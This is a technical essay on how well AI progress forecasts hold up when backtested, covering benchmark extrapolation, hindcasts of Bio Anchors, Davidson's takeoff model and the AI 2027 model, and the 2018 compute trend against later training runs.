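A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so forecasters usually fit S-curves to scores or convert them to an unbounded scale before fitting a trend. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) extrapolated scores to models with ten times more training compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Those models predate reasoning models, and the study is now mainly useful for its finding that averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks.

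Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Two use an S-curve to predict the score directly from either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from the date or the compute, then use an S-curve to turn that measure into a benchmark score.

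The paper tested two options for the general measure. One was the first principal component of a model's scores on several benchmarks, the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. Elo ratings come from chess and rise when a player beats strong opponents.

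The backtest used 38 models from a public leaderboard and an expanding window with three splits. At each split, the authors fitted the curves to the models so far and predicted the scores of the next group, which then joined the data for the next fit. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, the typical errors were:

| Predictor of the benchmark score | Error |
|---|---|
| Principal component | 0.068 |
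| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Logarithm of training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The principal component summarizes benchmark scores, so it isn't surprising that it predicts them best. But the four figures can't be compared as forecast errors, because a forecaster can choose a future date but doesn't know how much compute the best model will have used by then, let alone its Elo rating or principal component. Forecasting with the principal component requires extrapolating it first, which adds further error to the 0.068. The table therefore shows that general capability is a good guide to a particular score, but not how well anyone can forecast general capability.

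Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict Elo ratings, and Elo ratings to predict benchmark scores. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that agents with little special tuning would solve 54%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 80.9% at the end of 2025, so the 87% forecast was 6 points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. Before they published, OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9 points. The method beat that naive forecast, but one result on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will do so again. The 54% forecast is harder to grade, because published records track the best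 systems and not lightly tuned ones.

A more recent backtest, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a specific date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to an expanding window of data and measured its forecast errors from the next release up to 12 months ahead. It had chosen the six-month forecast as the main test beforehand.

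On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. On WeirdML a single straight line did best. That may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained them for, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that the data weren't enough to determine the growth rate. This result is useful for forecasting the next six months, but it doesn't establish which curve to use for a ten-year forecast.

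### Why backtests look better than real forecasts

The backtest on the ECI begins in June 2024, before any developer had released a reasoning model. Nobody would then have proposed separate lines for reasoning and other models, so a forecaster at the first origins couldn't have used the curve that performed best. The backtest is a fair way to ask whether progress accelerated, which was Epoch AI's question, but the curve's small errors don't show how well a forecaster in 2024 would have done.

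Trying many methods has a similar effect, because the method that does best on a short test probably does so partly by luck. Choosing the method on the early forecast origins and then testing it once on the later ones partly fixes this, but in AI it leaves very little data for either step.

Leakage, the accidental use of information from after the forecast origin, can also come through the data. The ECI example above used scores that Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, partly from benchmarks that didn't exist in mid-2024. The index itself didn't exist then either. To use the right data vintage, a forecaster would have to rebuild the ECI at each origin from the results published by that date.

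If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may contain the answers. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tested this with central bank texts and economic outcomes, and found that larger modern open models had memorized outcomes and could retrieve them when given a date. The researchers detected no resulting gain in accuracy in a realistic forecasting test, but they note that such tests have little statistical power with so few economic observations. Good backtest results on events before a language model's training cutoff are therefore hard to interpret, even when the prompt contains only information available before those events.

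Overlapping forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests. A ten-year forecast from 2000 and another from 2001 have nine years in common, so an unexpected boom in 2005 affects both. With a window of five changes, the 38-year transistor record yields 528 forecasts, but after the first window it has room for only three ten-year periods that don't overlap. Long records also supply a disproportionate share of the forecasts. US milk prices, with 79 years of data, account for about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's main results.

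Farmer and Lafond dealt with both problems. They simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same record lengths as the real data, ran the same overlapping forecasts on each, and tested whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. They also repeated the analysis with every technology weighted equally, and the results did not change qualitatively. AI backtests could use the same simulation method, though it can't add information missing from a short record.

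Data series on AI progress are very short. Epoch AI bases its current ECI trends on 13 reasoning models and 10 others that set a record on release. Some of these are hardly separate observations. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro two months apart, and their scores differ by 0.3 points. Pooling different measures helps less than pooling different technologies did, because the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index largely score the same AI models. Progress on all three sped up when reasoning models arrived.

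With so little data, random noise can also look like a change in trend. Ho and colleagues built a detector for accelerations and ran it on artificial data in which progress was steady apart from noise. It detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The choice of which technologies to test can bias a backtest in favour of trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their full records, including the years to be forecast, showed no significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. Farmer and Lafond disclosed the exclusions, which they made because they wanted to study improving technologies. But someone forecasting from a past date can't know which technologies will keep improving, and trend extrapolation is most likely to fail when a promising decline in cost stops. They also repeated the analysis on random halves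 of the remaining 53 technologies, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few of them but doesn't measure the effect of leaving out the 13.

AI benchmarks go through a similar selection. Researchers keep running a benchmark if new models improve on it, and they tend to lose interest if every score stays near zero. Epoch AI says its main constraint was finding benchmarks that span a wide range of models. Its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly. A trend that backtests well on those measures may not hold for work that is harder to grade, and far fewer long records of such work exist to test it on.

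## Replaying older timeline and takeoff models with later data

The backtests above extend single trends. A timeline or takeoff model combines several trends with assumptions about what they will lead to, so either could cause a wrong forecast. A hindcast can help identify which one did.

### Input error and structural error

The method is to run the model twice from the same starting date. One run uses the inputs the forecaster expected at the time, such as future spending on chips. The other uses the inputs that actually occurred. If M stands for the model, its total error splits in two:

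M(forecast inputs) − outcome = [M(forecast inputs) − M(actual inputs)] + [M(actual inputs) − outcome]

The first bracket is the input error and the second is the structural error. Suppose a model predicted a milestone for 2040, the milestone arrived in 2031, and rerunning the model with actual spending gives 2033. Seven of the nine years of error came from the spending forecast and two from the model. Structural error here covers both wrong equations and wrong fixed numbers, such as the amount of compute that transformative AI requires.

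Climate scientists need this distinction because future emissions depend on human choices as well as physics. As the climate science blog RealClimate (2019) points out, a model with perfect physics would still have projected the wrong warming if its developers had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2001. They used a shortcut instead of rerunning the old models. They divided each model's warming by its change in forcing, the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the Earth's energy balance, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

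implied response = 3.7 W/m² × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

They then calculated the same quantity from observations. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed temperature trend, and 14 were consistent with the observed response to forcing. In the best-known case, the "most plausible" scenario in James Hansen's 1988 model overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Since 1.54/1.27 is about 1.21, the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which was within the uncertainty.

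The correction also showed that some models had succeeded by luck. Several models from the 1970s responded rather strongly to forcing because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm. They also assumed too little forcing because they included only carbon dioxide. The two errors offset each other, so the temperature projections were about right.

Another of Hansen's scenarios used the same model but assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000, and it failed the test that the "most plausible" scenario passed. Hausfather and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction becomes unreliable when the assumed inputs differ greatly from the real ones.

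Climate scientists had decades of temperature readings to compare with the corrected projections. Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so AI forecasters can calculate the first bracket for its arrival date but not the second.

### Bio Anchors with the growth that occurred

Cotra's Bio Anchors report derived a compute requirement from six hypotheses about the human brain and compared it with three trends. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the trends as better algorithms, cheaper compute and a growing willingness to spend.

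In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compared these trends with later data. Alexander relied on an update of Davidson's takeoff model that John Crox had published in 2025, which took its new growth rates from Epoch AI. Converted to annual growth, the forecasts and later estimates are roughly:

| Input | Bio Anchors | Davidson's original model | Later estimates |
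|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year until about 2029 | 2.5-fold a year |
| Hardware (FLOP per dollar) | 1.3-fold | Slow growth | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | No separate term | No separate term | A further source of growth in compute |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 3-fold |

Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and hardware, and that the large error was in algorithms. The 1.4-fold spending growth in the table looks low because it applies only after 2025. Before that, Cotra expected spending to rise from a few million dollars to a billion in five years.

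According to Alexander, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and transformative AI lay roughly twelve orders of magnitude beyond that. At a growth rate of g, the crossing takes

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

At 3.6-fold growth a year, log₁₀(g) is 0.556 and the crossing takes about 22 years and comes in 2042. At 10.7-fold, log₁₀(g) is 1.03 and the crossing takes about 12 years and comes in 2032. The error from this input is therefore about ten years.

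Most of that comes from algorithms. Replacing the 1.3 in Alexander's figure with 3 raises overall growth to 3.6 × 3/1.3 = 8.3-fold a year, which puts the crossing at 13 years. This one correction removes more than eight of the ten years.

### How a study of image classifiers misled the forecast

Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six models, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year.

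Cotra then adjusted this rate down to about 1.3. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving image classifiers, but not on a transformative AI that didn't exist. Such an AI might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for just under a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3, and the rest was already in the image classifier data.

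Alexander explains the rest by saying that matching AlexNet had become easy, with most of the simple improvements already found, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement. A study that holds performance at the 2012 level can also miss gains that appear only at larger scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, does better than older designs at today's scale but worse at small scale. Researchers still dispute how to measure algorithmic progress, so the 3-fold figure is uncertain.

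Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least-researched part of the model. The forecast was still too narrow, because Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticized the model for treating core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values. Allowing any rate of algorithmic progress between 1.3 and 3 would by itself have given crossing times of 13 to 22 years in the calculation above.

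A sensitivity analysis might still have identified the wrong input as the most important. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared Cotra's inputs with those of participants in a forecasting tournament, and found that disagreement about how fast spending would double affected the results most. Its author thought it was "a bit of a stretch" to extend forecasts about image classifiers to transformative AI. A sensitivity analysis can only rank inputs over the range of values that people consider, and few people were considering 3-fold algorithmic progress.

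### Davidson's model with later data

Davidson's model adds feedback, in which automation both attracts investment and speeds up research. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines AGI as AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks, and weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The original settings put the training requirement for AGI at 10³⁶ effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms, and the model projected full automation of the economy in about 2040.

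Crox entered Epoch AI's growth rates, which imply about 12-fold growth in effective compute per year, and added an estimate of how much AI could already automate. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had put six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation. Starting from 2.5% and keeping that distance gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, 5,000 times lower than the original.

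| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Observed automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Simple division gives similar dates for the two rows with new growth rates. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024, 12-fold annual growth reaches 10³⁶ FLOP in about eight years and 2 × 10³² FLOP in about five.

Only the first change is a hindcast with actual inputs, and it accounts for about half of the twelve-year shift. The second replaces the compute requirement, the central number in both Bio Anchors and Davidson's model, with one calibrated to 2024. With Epoch AI's numbers alone, Davidson's model gives late 2034, not 2030 as Alexander writes. The 2030 date is Crox's average over several scenarios that include both changes. Crox calculated those scenarios in a spreadsheet that leaves out most of the feedback, so the 2030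 date provides little evidence about the part of Davidson's model that distinguishes it from Bio Anchors.

### Two figures for the original growth rate

Crox puts the original growth in effective compute at 2.5-fold a year, while Alexander puts it at 3.6-fold. Davidson's settings explain most of Crox's figure. In those settings, the world economy grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on compute by 19%, and the share of compute used for training by about 55%, which together give 1.9-fold growth. Inputs to software research grow by 18% a year, and each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency grows 1.23-fold a year (1.18^1.25). Multiplying 1.9 by 1.23 gives about 2.3, and population growth and slow hardware gains bring the total close to 2.5.

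Alexander's total includes the falling price of compute as a separate factor. If Alexander also used 1.9 for spending and 1.3 for algorithms, hardware would have to improve by about 46% a year for the total to reach 3.6. That is within Epoch AI's range of 35% to 60%, so most likely Alexander counted a full rate of hardware progress and Crox counted very little. Alexander may instead have written 3.6 by mistake, since it is also Alexander's figure for the actual growth in physical compute.

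At 2.5-fold growth a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which gives 2050, Cotra's published median. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4. Correcting only the algorithms parameter raises growth from 2.5-fold to 5.8-fold a year and gives a date of about 2036, not 2033. Alexander's claim that fixing this one parameter would have brought the forecast "very close" therefore depends partly on the higher starting rate.

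A single growth rate doesn't describe either model well. In Davidson's model, the share of compute used for training reaches a cap around 2029, after which physical compute grows by only about 25% a year until the feedback becomes the main driver of growth.

### Whether the structure was sound

Alexander concludes that Bio Anchors had the right structure and went wrong mainly on one parameter. He has a point, because many of Cotra's critics doubted that more compute would keep producing more capable AI, and it did. Nostalgebraist, a blogger who thought the model depended too heavily on Moore's law, also remarked that there was little support for its forecast of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the input that mattered most.

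But a hindcast can't be called successful until the outcome is known, and the corrected date of 2030 is still more than three years away. Alexander notes that the date "matches the current vibes", but current opinion could be wrong. It also isn't independent of these models. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have shaped that opinion, acknowledges that Davidson's model inspired many of its own modeling choices.

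Even an arrival in 2030 would be weak evidence that the compute requirement was correct. At 12-fold growth a year, a requirement a thousand times too high would make the forecast date less than three years too late, and a modest error in the growth rate could offset that.

Intermediate predictions offer a better test, and Davidson's original model seems to do badly on them. In its settings, automation begins at about 10³⁰ effective FLOP. By Crox's estimate, the best systems of late 2024 had used about a thousandth of that, so with actual compute, the model implies that they could automate nothing. Crox thought they could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. The threshold for research tasks is lower than for the whole economy, but not a thousand times lower. The growth rates can't account for this discrepancy, so the error looks structural. The evidence is weak, though, because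 Crox's range is a judgment, and Davidson's report acknowledges that quantities like the share of tasks are mostly not straightforward to measure.

The model's code also has a structural flaw that checking growth rates would not reveal. The code calculates the compute needed for early automation from the amount needed for full automation and the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder but leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the compute needed for 5% automation falls about twelvefold. Making the last tasks harder therefore causes AI to attract heavy investment about two and a half years earlier.

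Forecasters could also test the method on an earlier achievement such as machine vision, by estimating the compute needed to train something like the brain's visual system and checking when that much became available. Cotra's report didn't attempt this, and some critics suspected that the method would have given a date much too late. If so, it probably overestimated the compute needed for other abilities too. The test would need a fair definition of human-level vision, since the visual system does more than label photographs.

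Older brain-based forecasts are not encouraging. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used a similar method around 2000 and got dates in the late 2020s. These forecasts compared computers with the operations the brain performs each second, while Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model. Predicting AGI from when computers will match the brain can therefore give dates decades apart, depending on what the forecaster counts.

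Separating input error from structural error is also harder in AI than in climate science. Climate scientists can estimate forcing from gases and particles in the atmosphere without using the warming they want to explain. AI researchers have no independent measure of algorithmic progress because they infer it from how well AI systems perform. If reasoning models produce a jump in capability, one analyst may record faster algorithmic progress, while another may say that the forecasting model left out a new source of capability. The first treatment makes the forecasting model's structure look sound almost automatically, because the "actual" input already contains much of the outcome.

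In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate about 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, so its predictions can be checked soon. A forward test would need an agreed way to measure those shares, preferably chosen before the results are known.

### Running the AI 2027 model backwards

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, tried a different kind of replay on the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Instead of running the model forward from the past, titotal started from its settings for 2025 and ran it backwards, to see whether it gave a plausible history. This is a weaker test, because the run begins from values the forecasters already knew, but it needs only a small change to the code.

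The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that could do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete with 80% success, starting from 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. In its "superexponential" case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The model then sped up progress to account for AI helping with AI research.

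titotal found an impossible result in that last step. Going back to 2022, the model gave a research speed of about 0.6, where 1 means research without any AI help. AI tools would have had to slow research down by 40%. One of the forecasters had estimated that they sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024. The superexponential case also missed the earlier time horizons that METR had measured.

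The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which traces most of the problem to a bug. With Lifland's estimates, the research speed was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. If x is the fraction of the way between them, the code calculated

speed = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x

Running backwards makes x negative, and the speed soon falls below 1. Lifland had meant to apply this kind of growth only to the part of the speed above 1:

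speed = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x

In this version, the speed approaches 1 further back in time and never falls below it. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the speed is 1.87 instead of 3.06, so fixing the bug made the median arrival date nine months later.

With the fix, the research speeds roughly matched six people's estimates for past AI systems, which the forecasters had collected before looking at the new result. The superexponential case also fitted METR's data much better. The research speedup was probably responsible for much of the original mismatch. When titotal fitted the superexponential curve to METR's data without the speedup, the best fit had an initial doubling time of 4.6 months that shrank by 8.4% per doubling, close to the model's 4.5 months and 10%. But another accelerating curve with very different long-run forecasts fitted the same data about equally well.

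The forecasters admit that the good fit after the correction was largely luck, since they hadn't run this test before publishing and would have noticed the bug if they had. The plain exponential case fitted the earliest data worse after the correction. The forecasters had expected a poor fit there because they had deliberately chosen a doubling time shorter than the historical average of about seven months.

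The correction doesn't settle titotal's objection to the shape of the superexponential curve, in which the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. When another critic changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved only to 2035.

The forecasters reply that a much lower starting horizon should come with a longer starting doubling time, because they think the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is a reasonable defence of the equation, but it means users can't safely change one of these settings alone. A better test of the equation would be a proper hindcast that starts the curve in 2022, with the horizon and doubling time known then, and checks whether later doublings shortened at the predicted rate.

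The forecasters also argue that replays like titotal's shouldn't decide whether to trust a model. METR's series has few data points and combines three sets of tasks, and the trend could change for reasons that past data don't reveal. They put more weight on the argument that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. That argument doesn't show when the change would happen, so the timing is a matter of judgment. Even if a good fit to past data is little reason to trust a model, a research speed of 0.6 was enough to show that this one contained a mistake. The fix and other corrections, many of them prompted by titotal and another critic, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecast was published in April 2025, so this almost doubled the time from publication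 to the median.

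## Compute forecasts against the record

Bio Anchors and Davidson's model both depend on a projection of training compute, which forecasters can check long before any milestone arrives. The best-known extrapolation is now eight years old.

### The 2018 trend

OpenAI reported in *AI and compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled about every two years. The faster period ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

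The researchers chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. When they couldn't count a system's operations directly, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of peak. AlexNet's two chips had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second each and trained for about 5.5 days, which gives 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at a third of peak. A direct count came out 7% lower. The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

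OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, went further and told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

To extend the trend, we need a starting point. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The trend then implies, t months after October 2017,

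compute = 1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(t/3.4)

| Date | 2018 trend (FLOP) | Run for comparison (FLOP) | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9 × 10²⁵ | GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ | 300 times |
| June 2023 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | Epoch AI's estimate for the year's largest run, 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7,000 times |
| July 2025 | 2.8 × 10³¹ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 55,000 times |
| September 2026 | 5 × 10³² | Still Grok 4 | A million times |

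xAI's model Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Developers disclose so little that someone may well have trained a larger model since, but no one has trained one a million times larger, which is roughly what the 2018 trend implied for September 2026. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. At the same price per operation, the run implied by the trend would cost $500 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

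Compute growth fell behind the trend early. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but the trend implied more than 500 times as much.

### The predicted cost limit

Carey argued in July 2018 that cost would end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years. The largest experiment had cost about $10 million, and compute was growing tenfold roughly every year. The price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the bill had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's formula contains a slip. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which shortens the results below by three to six months.)

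Carey then considered how much anyone could spend, and set the limit for a company at $20 billion, about the whole annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend 1% of GDP, as it once did on the Manhattan Project. That would be $200 billion, which the trend would reach in 5 to 6 years. Specialized chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 to 4 years.

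Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, and Brockman's estimate of five years was too long. But no company came near the spending ceiling, and even Grok 4, seven years after Carey's forecast, cost $500 million, a fortieth of what Carey thought a company could afford. Carey had presented the dates as upper bounds and noted that the trend could stop sooner. A forecaster who instead assumed full-speed growth until the money ran out would have expected a $20 billion training run in 2022.

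The same calculation with current figures gives a later date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million in mid-2025 to $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in the spring of 2030. The ceiling on company spending has also risen, since OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

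Time may limit compute growth before money does. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Annual growth in compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers compensated by, for example, using more chips at once. The prediction is specific enough to check within a couple of years.

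### Why estimates of the growth rate differ

Epoch AI's estimates have been much lower and much steadier than OpenAI's. In 2022, Epoch AI found growth of about 4-fold a year since 2010. In May 2024, with three times as many compute estimates, it found 4.1-fold, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Its current figure is 5-fold a year since 2020, with an interval of 4 to 6, but this covers only frontier language models.

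The 2024 update also gives a separate estimate for the period since February 2022, which is the closest thing to a forward test of the earlier estimate. Growth was 4.4-fold a year, close to the extrapolated 4-fold, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. OpenAI's 11.5-fold falls just inside that interval, so two years of data on new models could hardly have distinguished the two trends. The difference is easy to see in the totals in the table above because errors in a growth rate compound.

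Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the start and end dates. Compute grew about 12-fold a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and 2.8-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. From AlexNet to Grok 4, it grew a billionfold in just under 13 years, or 5-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero was far above the long-run trend, so growth rates measured up to it are too high and rates measured from it are too low.

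The choice of models matters for the same reason. AlphaGo Zero plays a board game, so it can easily generate unlimited training data, and a series restricted to language models excludes it. OpenAI also chose its examples partly because they used a lot of compute.

"The frontier" also has to be defined. Epoch AI's current series uses the models that ranked in the top five by training compute. In an analysis of what drives the growth, it tried the top 5, 10 and 15 and found no statistically significant differences. Varying the start year between 2017 and 2019 also made little difference. These checks are reassuring, but they all use a definition based on compute.

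Defining the frontier by performance gives a very different answer. Epoch AI found that by September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5-fold a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. The most compute-intensive models kept to the faster trend, but some of them, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform rivals. A forecast of "frontier training compute" could therefore have been about right or nearly twenty times too high, depending on how it defined the frontier, which many forecasts don't state.

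Epoch AI calculated that if trends continued, about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. xAI's Grok-3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The forecast can soon be checked, but the count includes only publicly announced models whose compute outsiders can estimate. A low count in January could mean that growth has slowed, or just that developers have kept more of their compute figures secret.

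### One run, one company, and the capacity to serve users

"Compute growth" can mean growth in the compute used for a single training run, in all the compute a company uses, or in the capacity to run finished models (inference). These were clearly not interchangeable in 2025, though people often treat them as if they are.

OpenAI is the best example. Its total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, from about 390,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one Nvidia chip). Its spending on research and training compute rose less, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet the final training run for GPT-5, its flagship model that year, probably used less compute than the run for GPT-4.5.

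The reason was a change in training methods. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. From about September 2024, reasoning techniques made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a model takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would give the same overall performance. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and more time than it had under pressure from competitors.

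Final training runs are a small part of AI companies' R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. A company like OpenAI could therefore make its final runs several times larger without increasing its research budget, or double the budget while its final runs shrink.

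By late 2026 the measures were growing at quite different rates. The spending and inference figures come from Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November.

| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold a year |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | About 4-fold a year |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold a year |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold a year |
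| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold in a year |
| Arithmetic capacity of AI chips | 2.6-fold in a year |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as spending, because the price of compute changes. Chips now deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, which would turn 4-fold growth in spending into 6-fold growth in compute. But Anthropic rents most of its chips, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

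The last two rows of the table differ because Epoch AI's inference index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and all three limit a chip when it runs a model. A forecast of inference capacity extrapolated from arithmetic capacity would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year.

The right compute series to check depends on the model. Compute-requirement models compare a requirement with a single training run. Takeoff models need the compute available for experiments, which can keep rising even when final training runs stop growing. A forecast of how many AI workers a company could deploy depends on inference capacity. Forecasts of quantities further up the supply chain can also be accurate when forecasts of training compute are not. By June 2026, capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, which Epoch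 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as on track with its earlier projection. But that projection would have helped little in predicting the size of GPT-5.

Leading AI companies' compute can't outgrow the world's indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. Investment in AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and would have to more than double annually to sustain 4-fold growth. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Extrapolating one company's compute growth into the 2030s therefore assumes some of the economic acceleration that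 a takeoff model is supposed to predict.

### What a correct compute forecast confirms

A correct forecast of training compute supports a model's projections of inputs. Even this support is limited, because compute grows through more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and errors in forecasting each of these can cancel out.

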